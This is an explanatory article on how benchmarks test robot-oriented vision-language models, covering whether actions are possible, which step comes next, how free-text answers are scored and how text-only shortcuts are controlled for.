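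A question writer might instead take a later step from the same recording and count it as impossible at the start. This works only if the later step depends on an earlier one, as when a robot has to open a fridge before taking out a bottle. But a robot that put a cup in the sink and then picked up a used tissue could have picked up the tissue first, so counting that step as impossible would be wrong. The list of steps alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a person has to check each one.

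Some RoboFail questions in NVIDIA's benchmark are harder than those about absent objects because all the objects are present but a physical constraint prevents the action. For example, a robot may be holding an egg over a pot that still has its lid on. The model has to detect the lid and infer that the robot must remove it first. NVIDIA's 7B model, after both stages of its training, scored 86.8% on the RoboVQA questions and 62.0% on the RoboFail questions. The gap is only a rough measure of the difference between an absent object and a physical block, because both scores include completion questions and NVIDIA trained the model on RoboVQA. The NVIDIA team attributed errors on RoboFail to poor reasoning about complicated affordances, missed visual details and too much deliberation over unfamiliar questions.

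The answer key relies on a person's judgement of whether something physically blocks the action. That judgement is reliable for a lidded pot but much less so for a plate that might just fit into a crowded rack. Dropping every question on which careful viewers disagree would remove the errors, but also the borderline cases where a robot most needs help.

Trying the action gives a better answer key than asking people to judge it from a video. A developer can save the state of a simulated scene, run the action from that state 100 times and count the successes. The result is a success rate, so a yes/no question needs a threshold. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, it planned all 21 test requests correctly but carried out only 33% of them, because the robot's movements failed. Most people who watched a clip of that robot in front of a drawer would say it could open the drawer.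 SayCan defines "possible" as a probability, and whether one chance in three counts as "yes" depends on how serious a failure would be.

### Possible for which robot

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, tested whether vision-language models take the robot's body into account. Their images and videos showed 100 kinds of object, such as books, pebbles and metal rods, and came from real robots' cameras and a video generator. People labelled what each of seven robots could do with each object. One was a humanoid with a person's abilities. The other six were cylinders 30 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres tall, each with one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting.

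Whether a robot can lift an object depends heavily on its body. The humanoid is labeled as able to lift 93 of the 100 kinds of object, and the lifting robot only one, because it has to get underneath an object to raise it. If a benchmark used the question "Can the robot lift this?" without describing the robot, its answer would be wrong for one of the two robots in 92 cases.

Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 a short description of a robot and an image, and asked them to list the available actions and the objects that allowed each one. The models rarely listed an action that the robot could not do, but they often left out actions that it could. They were especially likely to miss new uses of tools and unusual ways of handling objects. Jones and colleagues conclude that the models are conservative, which is safer than overestimating what a robot can do but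 would leave its abilities unused.

Part of this caution may come from the open format. When asked about the humanoid, the models often listed other human actions instead of "push" or "lift", and the scoring counted each missing action as an error. But a model that doesn't mention pushing a book might still classify the action as possible for a humanoid. Yes/no questions about the same objects would show whether the models classify the missing actions as impossible.

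Yes/no questions about whether a robot can perform an action can be hard to answer because the model usually sees the robot but receives no specification. A video shows roughly how far an arm reaches and how wide its gripper opens, but seldom how much weight it can carry. A full bucket of water and an empty one look alike from the side, and many robot arms can lift only the empty one. A question writer could add a sentence such as "The arm can carry up to two kilograms", but then the model also needs to estimate the weight of the bucket.

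A recorded step that succeeded under remote control, as in RoboVQA, may still be beyond the robot's own policy, and a step that is easy for human fingers may be impossible for a two-jawed gripper. Newer question sets vary the robot on purpose. Xie, Chen and colleagues had experts write the questions for RoboVista, which covers 39 tasks in six areas of robotics and includes different kinds of robot bodies.

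### When something else has to happen first

Many actions are impossible now but possible in a minute. A microwave that is heating somebody's lunch can't heat an egg until the lunch is done. A yes/no answer doesn't distinguish these actions from ones that will stay impossible. The distinction matters for planning because it determines whether the robot should wait, do something else first or give up.

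*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark built around this problem. A simulated agent has to carry out an instruction, such as "Put cloth into the drawer", in a virtual kitchen or bathroom, rather than answer multiple-choice questions. The task design comes from an older benchmark, ALFRED, but in some tasks an object is not ready for use: a microwave is running, a plate or pan has already been used, or a cloth is dirty. The instruction doesn't mention this, so the agent has to notice it and wait or clean the object first.

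The remaining tasks use the same kinds of instruction, but every object is ready, so a drop in success between the two groups shows the effect of the hidden condition. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in rooms the agents had not seen during training. FILM and CAPEAM are agents from 2021 and 2023.

| Agent | Every object ready (502 tasks) | Some object not ready (493 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
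| FILM | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| FILM with ADAPT | 21.5 | 10.8 |
| CAPEAM | 37.1 | 1.4 |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.2 | 3.7 |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT, using GPT-4o | 37.3 | 1.4 |
| SayCan | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CAPEAM's success rate falls from 37% to about 1% when an object is not ready. SayCan also fails when every object is ready, so its zero in the second column is not evidence about affordances.

Chen and colleagues propose ADAPT, a module that checks an object before the agent acts on it. A small vision-language model receives one picture of that type of object ready for use, one of it not ready, and the agent's current view, and classifies the object as available or unavailable. If the object is unavailable, a language model chooses a response, such as waiting or cleaning, and the agent then returns to its original step. In one example, an agent called CAPEAM had to heat an egg while the microwave was busy.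 It tried to open the microwave, failed, and turned left and right until the attempt ended after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited and finished in 206 steps.

In the paper's main result, ADAPT raised FILM's overall success in unseen rooms from 9.3% to 16.2% (93 to 161 tasks), a relative gain of 73%. Of the 68 extra successes, 44 were in tasks with an unready object. The other 24 were in tasks where every object was ready, so ADAPT had nothing to detect and those successes need another explanation. With ADAPT, CAPEAM's successes in the 493 tasks with an unready object rose only from 7 to 18. These tasks are different wordings of 101 demonstrations, so they are not 493 independent tests.

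The module's check is the part of the study most like a yes/no benchmark question. After training on examples from the simulator, the small model classified 75% of objects correctly, beating several larger commercial models by more than 10 points on average. It did best on microwaves (96%) and pans (90%), which fill much of the picture. In one failure, the microwave was half out of view, so the module mistook a dishwasher for it, judged the dishwasher unavailable and made the agent wait.

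Chen and colleagues also gave CAPEAM the true state of every object from the simulator. CAPEAM completed 6% of tasks alone, 28% with ADAPT and 46% with the true states. These success rates are much higher than those in the full results, so the comparison presumably covers only some of the tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is recognising the state of objects, and the increase from 28% to 46% supports this. But CAPEAM still failed more than half of the tasks when it had the true states, so recognition is not the only problem.

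DynAfford mixes physical conditions with conditions based on what people want. An agent can't put an egg in an occupied microwave. It can physically put a dirty cloth in a drawer, but the task counts as failed because people want clean cloths in their drawers. A model that answers "yes" to "Can the robot put the cloth in the drawer?" is right about the physics but wrong by DynAfford's standard.

### A locked drawer, an empty can and a double yellow line

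Suppose a clip shows a robot in front of a closed drawer, and the question is whether the robot can open it. The drawer is locked, but nothing in the picture shows this. If the correct answer is marked "no" because the robot later pulled at the drawer and failed, the question is unfair, since a careful viewer would answer "yes". The question becomes fair if the clip includes the first failed pull, because the model can then work out that the drawer is locked or stuck, although the handle looks the same. Gibson's idea that affordances are visible fails for the lock, but a viewer can see the result of pulling at the drawer.

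When a watering can is empty, "tip the can over the plant" is possible but "water the plant" is not. NVIDIA's definition covers both, so the question writer has to state which one is meant. The robot could also fill the can at a tap and then water the plant. If that counts as possible, so does nearly anything a robot could do after enough preparation, and the question is no longer useful. RoboVQA's phrase "possible right now" prevents this, and benchmarks without it need some other limit on preparation.

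Under Gibson's definition, an unsafe action can still be possible, since a cliff affords falling. NVIDIA's definition of action affordance mentions only possibility, but *Cosmos-Reason1* places the ability under respecting physical constraints, which it describes as including safety. Possibility and safety can conflict in questions about driving. In one example from *Cosmos-Reason1*, a car drives along a narrow street with a double yellow line and oncoming traffic. The model reasons that the line prohibits a lane change and then treats the lane change as impossible. But a car can physically cross a painted line, and a driver sometimes has to, for instance to get around a fallen tree.

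Robot developers need to know both whether an action is possible and whether it is safe, because the right response differs. If a robot can't reach a pan, it should move closer or ask for help. If it can reach the pan only by passing its arm over a lit stove, it should refuse or wait until the stove is off. If a model answers "no" in both cases, developers can't tell which action is dangerous. SayCan's success estimates can be high for the dangerous action, because the robot earns the full reward for picking up the pan even if its arm passes over the flame. A benchmark can test the two judgments separately by asking first whether the robot can do the action and then whether it should, using clips in which the answers differ.

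## Which action comes next?

At most moments a robot could safely do dozens of things, but only a few would help with its task. Next plausible action prediction tests whether a model can pick one of those few. The answer marked correct is usually what the person or robot in the recording did next, but that action isn't always the most plausible, and others are often plausible too.

### What "next" can mean

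Suppose a robot has to pack a sandwich, an apple and a carton of juice into a lunch box and then close the lid. In the recording, an operator steers the robot through these steps in order.

- The step the demonstrator took at the start was to pack the sandwich.
- A plausible step is anything a sensible person might do at that moment, so packing the apple or the juice is just as plausible.
- A step that leads to the goal leaves the robot able to finish without undoing anything. If the lid of a smaller box closes only when the carton lies flat on the bottom, packing the sandwich first is plausible but doesn't lead to the goal, because somebody has to take it out again.
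- The best step depends on what the developer cares about. It is the juice if she wants an uncrushed sandwich, and the item closest to the gripper if she wants speed.

A recording directly shows only what the demonstrator did, but a robot's planner needs a step that leads to the goal. *Ego2World* (2026) compares matching the demonstrator with reaching the goal by turning annotated cooking videos into simulated kitchens, where an agent's actions change the state of the objects. Scores for matching the annotated actions overestimated how well agents reached the right final state, and the two measures ranked the agents differently. An agent could choose a plausible kind of action but apply it to the wrong object or in the wrong part of the kitchen.

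To know whether a step leads to the goal, a model has to predict what the step will change. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tests this prediction separately from whether the step can be carried out. RoboBrain 2.5, a model trained for robotics, scored 44.0 on judging whether a step could be carried out and did worse at predicting its effects.

Some questions about the next action require predicting what a person will do rather than planning. In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) showed models short first-person clips of people cooking, painting or repairing things and asked what the person would most likely do next, without stating a goal. In NVIDIA's driving questions, "most likely" also refers to what the driver will do, not where the car should go.

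### The argument behind the format

Developers treat a right answer as evidence that a model can plan. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The step that follows in the recording is a plausible next step.
2. None of the other options is plausible at that moment.
3. Only a model that understands the task, and how far the robot has got, can reliably tell the plausible option from the others.

If all three hold, a model that reliably chooses the recorded step understands the task.

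The recorded next step is usually plausible when a skilled operator demonstrates the task. This is less certain in HoloAssist, the collection of headset videos in NVIDIA's benchmark, because it deliberately includes people's mistakes and their corrections. If a clip ends just before a mistake, the recorded next step is the wrong thing to do. In BridgeData V2, a script instead of a human operator moves the arm in about one recording in six, so the next movement may reflect only how somebody programmed the path.

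The third premise fails if the wording of the options reveals the answer. But the premise that the other options are implausible causes the most trouble, because many everyday tasks have steps that a person can do in any order.

The lunch box example shows how much this can matter. A question writer can cut the recording at four points and offer the same four options each time: pack the sandwich, pack the apple, pack the juice, or close the lid. The last column gives the average score of a perfect planner that chooses at random among the steps that would work.

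| Already in the box | Options that would work | Key | Perfect planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sandwich, apple, juice | Sandwich | 33% |
| Sandwich | Apple, juice | Apple | 50% |
| Sandwich and apple | Juice | Juice | 100% |
| All three items | Close the lid | Close the lid | 100% |

The perfect planner averages 71%. A model that can't plan how to pack a box could score higher by learning a habit of the demonstrators, such as usually handling objects in the order the instruction names them.

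NVIDIA's questions from AgiBot and HoloAssist carry this risk because their wrong options come from the same job as the right answer. For AgiBot, NVIDIA sampled the options at random from the subtasks in the same recording. For HoloAssist, it sampled them from the other small steps in the same larger activity. These options are harder to reject than steps from other recordings, but each is a real part of the job. If one of them could also have been done next, it is wrong only because the demonstrator did it later.

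NVIDIA's staff refined the options by hand, which probably removed some of these cases, but *Cosmos-Reason1* doesn't report how many questions had interchangeable steps. All seven models in its 2025 results scored higher on HoloAssist than on AgiBot, some by more than 25 points. The HoloAssist activities may have a stricter order, or the models may have seen more video of people than of robots. To find out, somebody would have to check the 200 questions and mark every option that would work.

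*ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026), a report on a model that reasons about tasks, defines the next step in a way that allows for free order. It treats a task as a set of steps, some of which must come before others. At time *t*, the permitted next steps form a set that it calls the frontier:

F(t) = all steps that are not yet done and whose required earlier steps are all done

At the start, the frontier of the lunch-box task contains three steps, and closing the lid isn't one of them. A failed step counts as not done, so it stays on the frontier until the robot succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to put a block in a bowl and the bowl in a microwave. It opens the microwave door, but its arm fails to reach the bowl. The correct next step is to move the arm to the bowl again, but a model that follows the usual list of steps without checking the result would skip this retry.

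According to *ACE-Brain-0.7*, when all the options come from one recording, they already list the steps, so a wrong answer shows that the model misjudged how far the task had progressed. This holds only if the steps have one possible order. A model that answers "pack the apple" at the start of the lunch-box recording has judged the progress correctly, even though its answer is marked wrong. The paper's own question-and-answer data also use the step that actually followed as the answer, although its definition would accept any step on the frontier.

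Pan and colleagues measured how often more than one next step is reasonable. Three people watched 320 short clips that stop just before the outcome of the current step, and in 32.8% of cases they found several reasonable next actions. Stating a goal and offering only four options would lower that figure, but probably not to zero.

When several steps could come next, a question writer can count all of them as correct, which requires somebody to record which steps depend on which. She can also put the order into the goal ("pack the sandwich first"), which makes the question easier. Or she can ask which step can't come next. At the start of the lunch-box recording, the only correct answer is closing the lid, and a model needs to know how the steps depend on each other to find it.

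### "Move left" and "place the cucumber in the bag"

Even when the options within each question share a level of detail, that level can vary between questions. In NVIDIA's benchmark, the answers are movements such as "move left" in questions from BridgeData V2, and subtasks such as "place cucumber in the bag" in questions from AgiBot.

Suppose a gripper holds a cucumber above a table, and an open bag stands to its left and a little lower. At the level of subtasks, the next step is to place the cucumber in the bag, whichever path the arm takes. At the level of movements, the recorded step might be "move left", but "move down" would also bring the cucumber closer to the bag, and a diagonal movement would do both. The order of the two movements usually depends on the operator's preference.

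The two levels also test different abilities. To choose "move left", a model has to compare the gripper's position with the bag's and know whether "left" means the camera's left or the robot's, but it needs very little knowledge of how people pack groceries. To choose "place the cucumber in the bag", it has to know what the robot has already packed and what it is holding, but it needs only a rough idea of where the bag is.

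Movements are also much shorter than subtasks, so it matters more exactly where the clip ends. If a clip runs slightly too long, the correct movement can change from left to down, while the correct subtask stays the same for several seconds.

NVIDIA's first stage of training raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by about 21 points on BridgeData V2 but only 9 on AgiBot. The gain may be larger on BridgeData V2, whose questions ask about movements, because the training data taught the model the habits of one robot set-up, such as how its operators approach an object. With only 100 questions per source, the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance. The AgiBot score is much more useful than the BridgeData V2 score to a developer who wants a model to direct a VLA with short instructions.

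### EgoPlan-Bench and EgoPlan-Bench2

The best-known multiple-choice tests of the next action use first-person videos from head-mounted cameras. *EgoPlan-Bench* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023) has 4,939 questions drawn from two large video collections, Epic-Kitchens, which covers cooking, and Ego4D, which covers daily life more broadly. Each question gives a goal, such as mixing meat with yogurt, and a video of what the person has done so far. The last frame shows the person's current view. The model chooses one of four next actions.

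The team built the questions from time-stamped descriptions of what each person did. GPT-4 grouped these actions into goals and subgoals, and the team kept the goals that took between 4 and 20 actions. Each action in a goal became the correct answer to one question, with three other actions from the same goal as the wrong answers. The video stops half a second before the correct action begins, so that a hand already touching a tap, for example, doesn't reveal the answer.

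Automatic construction of this kind produces the lunch box problem, so Chen and colleagues relied on people to remove it. They assigned each question to two of ten annotators, who answered independently. They told the annotators to choose an action that served the goal and involved objects visible in the last frame. If several actions qualified, the annotators were to choose the one that should come earliest, and if more than one option still seemed reasonable, they were to skip the question. The team kept only the questions on which both annotators' answers matched the recording.

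This filtering makes the answer keys much more reliable than drawing steps at random from one recording. But it removes tasks whose steps can be done in different orders, which are common in homes, so a high score mainly reflects performance on tasks whose order people agree on. It also leaves the benchmark without an independent human score, because the annotators are right on every remaining question by definition, and a third person might get some wrong.

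The remaining questions can be difficult. In one, the goal is to store leftover food, and the correct next step is to close the container before putting it away. In another case, a model proposed pouring olive oil on a salad after the person in the video had already done so. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, had the best score on the larger part of the benchmark, 38.0%. Most of the 27 other models scored between 26% and 29%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

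A year later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EgoPlan-Bench2*, extended the method beyond kitchens. Their test has 1,321 questions about 1,113 videos in 24 scenarios, which include laundry, gardening, hairdressing, laboratory work and blacksmithing. The videos last from a few seconds to five minutes. Qiu and colleagues also added several automatic checks before the human one:

- GPT-4 sorts the steps of a goal by meaning, and each distractor comes from a different group, so that two options don't describe the same action in different words.
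- Software looks for a last frame in which the objects needed for the next action are visible. It rejects a frame if another model, InternVL-1.5, can name the next action from that frame alone.
- GPT-4 tries to answer each question from the text, and the team deletes those it gets right.

The human annotators then answer each question, and it stays only if their answer matches the key.

The benchmark leaves out questions that InternVL-1.5 and GPT-4 could answer, which makes it especially hard for models like them. Of the 21 models that Qiu and colleagues tested, most scored between 23% and 27%, and GPT-4V scored highest, at 32.6%. The filter accounts for some of that difficulty, but should matter less for later models with different strengths. GPT-4V gained about ten points when it was given extra information before answering. The most useful information about the past was a short, ordered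 list of the actions the person had already done. GPT-4V evidently lost many points because it couldn't follow the video, and only some because it couldn't plan.

Newer models score higher on both tests. In *Fast-ThinkAct*, Huang, Man and colleagues (January 2026) reported 42.4% on EgoPlan-Bench2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.4% for their own small model, which had EgoPlan-Bench material in its training data. Progress is clearer on the older EgoPlan-Bench. The table gives scores for that test and for NVIDIA's embodied reasoning benchmark from *ACE-Brain-0.7*, which appeared in November 2026.

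| Model | EgoPlan-Bench | NVIDIA's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| ACE-Brain-0.7 (9B) | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| PhysBrain 1.5 (8B) | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8 | 62.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 44.3 | 73.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 33.3 | 61.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scores about twice as high as GPT-4V did in 2023. The evaluation set-ups may differ in detail, but that would explain little of so large a gain. A model that picks the correct answer three times out of four, when all the options are steps of the same job, follows what people do in these videos reasonably well.

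NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-32B has the largest drop in score between the two tests, from 73.9% on NVIDIA's benchmark to 44.3% on EgoPlan-Bench. The tests are not equivalent, since NVIDIA's also has yes/no questions, but GPT-6 Astra's score drops by less than two points. Much of Cosmos-Reason2's ability to choose the next step therefore seems limited to the recordings and question styles NVIDIA uses, rather than extending to people's everyday tasks in general.

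### Marking answers without options

In actual use, a planner has to produce the next step itself rather than choose from four options, so some benchmarks ask for free-text answers. Developers need a way to mark those answers.

The quickest way to score a written answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. BLEU, a measure first used for machine translation, finds the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU-1 uses only single words, while BLEU-4 multiplies the shares for all four lengths and takes the fourth root. An answer shorter than the reference loses points.

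| Answer | Right step? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "place cup in basin" | Yes | 30 | 0 |
| "put the cup in the fridge" | No | 83 | 76 |

The wrong answer scores higher because it differs from the reference in only one word, even though a robot needs that word most.

When Sermanet and colleagues introduced RoboVQA, they had people mark the free-text answers. Later developers often score the same questions with BLEU. Huang and colleagues report both BLEU on RoboVQA and accuracy on EgoPlan-Bench2, which lets us compare how the two measures rank models. On EgoPlan-Bench2, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.4%, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, scored 28.5%, close to guessing. On RoboVQA the order was reversed, with an average BLEU score of 34.8 for Qwen and 28.9 for Gemini. Fast-ThinkAct scored 60.8 on RoboVQA.

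Gemini's answers on RoboVQA were probably longer than the reference answers or worded differently, rather than worse. Fast-ThinkAct's training data included RoboVQA, so it had learned the short style of the reference answers. RoboVQA's BLEU scores also cover its yes/no questions, which makes them an even worse guide to planning.

A language model can instead judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing, so an answer is no longer marked wrong for saying "basin". This solves the problem of wording but not the problem of order, because the model will still correctly judge "pack the apple" and "pack the sandwich" to be different.

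Pan and colleagues scored the same answers with two judges. One compared each proposed next step with what the person did, and scored Qwen3-VL-32B at 30.4 out of 100. The other rated whether the person could carry out the proposed step at once, using the clip but not the reference, and scored it at 72.7. Across 15 tested models, the gap averaged about 29 points. The judges were different models, so part of the gap may come from one scoring more leniently. Still, many of the proposed steps were probably feasible, even though the person did something else.

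In that test, Pan and colleagues also showed four models versions of 508 clips that continued long enough to show the next step. The average score rose from 39.3 to 52.5. Even with the answer on screen, the models still lost nearly half the points, presumably because they misread the video or described the action differently from the annotators.

### A graph of permitted orders

Luo and colleagues designed RoboBench's scoring to allow for steps that can be done in any order. Their method applies to whole plans, where a model sees the first image and writes every step. The average plan has nearly seven steps and the longest has 55. For each task, people drew a graph with a point for each action and an arrow wherever one action has to come before another. In the lunch-box example, an arrow would run from each of the three items to the lid, with no arrows between the items.

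A judging model then gives two marks out of ten. For the first, called node correctness, it counts how many actions in the graph also appear in the proposed plan, with the same skill, object and details. For the second, task completion, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks at the first image and works out the starting situation, for example that the lid is open and the apple is on the table.
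2. It lists the changes that the task requires, such as the apple being in the box.
3. It uses the graph to check which changes must come before others.
4. It goes through the plan action by action, checks whether each is possible in the situation so far, updates the situation and notes which of the required changes have happened.

The final score is the sum of the two marks divided by 20. The "simulation" is the judging model's written reasoning about what would happen, and it uses no robot or physics program.

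With this method, a plan that packs the juice, the apple and then the sandwich before closing the lid gets full marks, although the demonstrator used another order. A plan that closes the lid first and then tries to pack the three items gets at most 2 out of 10 for completion, since at best one of the four required changes happens. It still gets 10 for node correctness because it names all the right actions. Its final score is between 0.5 and 0.6, which is generous for a plan that packs none of the food.

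Luo and colleagues checked the graph method by comparing its scores with people's judgments of the same plans. The correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for a language model that rated plans on criteria such as whether they were rational and used the right objects. Based on the squared correlations, the graph method accounts for about 69% of the variation in human judgments and the language model for about 53%.

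Four judging models also marked the same 200 plans. Their agreement coefficient, where 1 is complete agreement, was 0.95 on node correctness and 0.85 on task completion. The task completion coefficient was slightly higher, 0.90, when the judges followed scoring rules without simulating the plan. So simulation didn't make the judges more consistent with each other, and its value depends on whether it makes them more accurate.

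Preparing the graphs takes a lot of human work, and an error in one affects every plan for that task. When the team deliberately altered one in ten reference actions in a sample of 30 plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by about one point, GPT-5's by nearly seven and Claude Opus 4.7's by nearly nine.

### People score below the models

RoboBench also has 842 questions about the next step alone, and these don't use the graph. A model sees about 11 images of the task so far and has to write the next action as a skill from a given list, an object and any details, such as "move to" with "apple" and "plate". A judging model compares this with a single reference action. The skill scores 1 if it matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The object and the details each score 0, 0.5 or 1, and the final score is the average of the three.

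The table gives the average scores out of 100 for people and for some of the 18 models, in four groups of questions.

| | Explicit instructions | Single-arm robots | Materials of objects | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.3 | 27.5 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.5 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.8 | 50.7 | 47.0 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
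| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.7 | 50.9 | 44.8 | 37.0 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 38.2 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 46.9 |

At least one model scores higher than people in every column. On single-arm robots, all 18 models do, and so does GPT-5.4 when it receives no images. The two small open models at the bottom of the table each have the highest score in one column. The last column has only 32 questions, so its ranking means little.

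People with a background in robotics who watch a robot move things around a table probably know what it should do next at least as well as a model that can't see the table. The scores therefore make more sense as a measure of how closely an answer matches one reference answer, which people could fail to match in several ways.

More than one next action can be reasonable, for example when the order of steps can vary. If the robot could pick up either of two cups, a person who names the one that isn't in the answer key loses credit for the object.

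The next step also depends on the level of detail. Gemini drafted the reference steps and was instructed to divide the recording as finely as possible, with one verb per step. Someone who watches a robot pick up an apple would naturally say the next step is to put it on the plate, but the reference step may be only to move to the plate, with the release as a separate step.

The scoring also introduces errors. An answer that uses "grasp" where the reference has "pick up" gets no marks for the skill and therefore none for the details, so it can earn at most a third of the marks. In one example from the judge's instructions, the reference is to push a drawer's handle to open it, and the answer is to push the drawer closed. The answer earns 1 for the skill, 0.5 for the object and 0.5 for the details, a total of two thirds. A robot that followed it would do the opposite of what the task requires,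 but a planner with that score would outscore the average person in every column.

It is also unclear how Luo and colleagues obtained the human scores. Their protocol describes people judging whether a proposed plan could be carried out and would complete the task, not writing the next step in the required format. If people did write their own answers, they may have lost marks because they were unfamiliar with the format. On whole plans, where the graph does allow for different orders, people averaged 54.5, still lower than 14 of the 18 models, so free order can't be the only reason for the low human scores.

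*ACE-Brain-0.7* removed the fixed format and had every model answer in ordinary language, so its scores are not comparable with those above. On the next step, GPT-6 Astra scored 34.7, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.0, and ACE-Brain-0.7, which has far fewer parameters than most leading models, scored 52.1. The other two models did better on whole plans, where GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 and ACE-Brain-0.7 scored 67.7. The paper concludes that knowing the steps of a task doesn't imply knowing how far a robot has got with it.

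The paper's scores for single-arm robots also suggest another explanation. ACE-Brain-0.7 scored 61.0 on choosing the next step, compared with 35.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 38.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. The three scored about the same on judging whether a given step was complete, at 78.7, 76.6 and 78.2. If the two large models were much worse at reading a robot's progress, they should also have been worse at judging completion. ACE-Brain-0.7 was trained on millions of questions, more than half of them from robot recordings, and the correct answer to its next-step questions was the recorded step. It may instead have learned how people who label robot data tend to divide and order a job.

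Luo and colleagues could test this without collecting new recordings. They already have graphs for the whole plans, so for episodes used in both kinds of question, they could accept any next step the graph permits. They could also have several people answer each question in their own words and publish how often the answers agree. If the human scores rose to 80 or 90, the single reference answer was the problem. If people still scored around 45, the images probably don't show enough to settle the next step, and a model's score on those questions would be a poor measure of how well it plans.

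## Answering correctly without using the video

A model can sometimes answer a question about a robot's surroundings from the text of the question alone. On RoboBench's whole-plan questions, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher without images than with them. Such an answer earns full marks, but it would be the same whatever the robot's camera showed, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do in an unusual scene.

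### Clues in the question and the options

A model's most useful clue is its knowledge of how everyday tasks go. It can guess without the video that a robot putting milk in a fridge will open the door first and close it last. It can't tell from this knowledge how far the robot has got, but the question and its options may narrow that down.

Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?*, print a next-subtask question about a robot in the produce section of a supermarket. Option A is to take an onion from the shelf. Option B is to put the onion that the robot is holding into a bag in the shopping cart. Options C and D both read "None". A model can discard C and D at once, so random guessing between the other two scores 50% instead of 25%. The question also states that the robot is already performing one subtask. Taking an onion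 from the shelf normally starts the job, so B is the better bet even for a model that has seen nothing. (It isn't a certain bet, because the robot might be fetching several onions.)

The item probably comes from the AgiBot part of NVIDIA's benchmark, which Dissanayake and colleagues reuse. If many AgiBot items have blank options like these, random guessing scores well above 25% on them. Because the wording describes a robot partway through a job, a model that has learned the usual order of steps can often rule out the option that comes first in that order.

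The form of the options can also reveal the answer. Question writers tend to add words to the correct option to make it defensible, as in "put the cup in the sink without moving the plates", and leave the wrong ones short. A model that always picks the longest option then does well. In NVIDIA's driving questions, questions with a longer wording always had the answer "no". The correct answer may also appear under one letter more often than the others, and a model may happen to prefer that letter.

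### Controls

Developers can check for these clues in several ways.

| Control | What the developer does | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Gives the model the question and options without the video | Answers that the text gives away |
| Majority-answer baseline | Scores a program that always gives the most common correct answer | An uneven answer key |
| Shuffled options | Asks again with the options in a different order | A preference for one letter |
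| Free answer | Asks the same question without options | Elimination and clues in the options |
| Flipped pair | Asks the same question about two clips that have different answers | Answers that don't depend on the clip |

The strictest version of shuffling is a circular test. The developer asks a four-option question four times, shifting the options by one letter each time, and counts the question as correct only if the model picks the right option all four times. A model that always answers C is right only once, so it fails. Random guessing passes one question in 256 on average.

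In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained SenseNova-SI, a family of models, on about eight million examples, most of them about spatial reasoning. Citing circular tests and controlled experiments, they conclude that the models acquired spatial abilities and did not exploit memorisation, annotation biases or shortcuts. A circular test can support only a small part of this conclusion. If the correct option is the longest, or the only sensible one, it remains so under every letter, and a model that uses that clue passes all four runs. To rule out clues in the content, a developer also needs the text-only run.

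### RoboBench without images

Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on RoboBench once with images and once with the text alone. The table gives scores out of 100. Where the paper reports groups of questions separately, the table gives the lowest and highest group scores.

| Type of question | Form of the answer | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | Written plan | 73.7 | 70.9 |
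| Next step | Written step | 37.0–43.0 | 42.2–49.5 |
| Is the subtask complete? | Yes or no | 41.5–52.9 | 51.2–67.9 |
| Perception | Multiple choice | 27.1 | 56.2 |
| What went wrong? | Multiple choice | 22.3 | 46.2 |

The planning questions are open-ended, so GPT-5.4 could not eliminate options or favour particular answer letters. Without the picture of the scene, it still outscored 15 of the 18 models that were given it. Only three models, all Claude models, did better. People, who saw the scene, averaged 54.5.

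Images made hardly any difference overall, despite the blind run's three-point lead. With images, GPT-5.4 scored higher in eight of the ten groups of planning tasks, by up to six points. The blind run's lead comes from the other two groups, mainly from tasks that depend on the physical attributes of objects, where it scored 80.4 against 64.8 with images. The plain mean of the ten groups is almost identical, 70.2 without images and 70.3 with them, so Luo and colleagues' average presumably gives more weight to groups with more questions.

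A comparison within the same benchmark suggests why. Luo and colleagues wrote some instructions in two forms, with the same image and the same reference plan. The explicit form names the action and its object, as in "Retrieve a drink", and the implicit form only hints at it, as in "I'm thirsty". On explicit instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 74.9 without images and 74.6 with them. On implicit instructions, it scored 38.5 without images and 50.8 with them. A model can write the usual steps from memory if the instruction says what to move and where, but otherwise it has to look at what is on the table.

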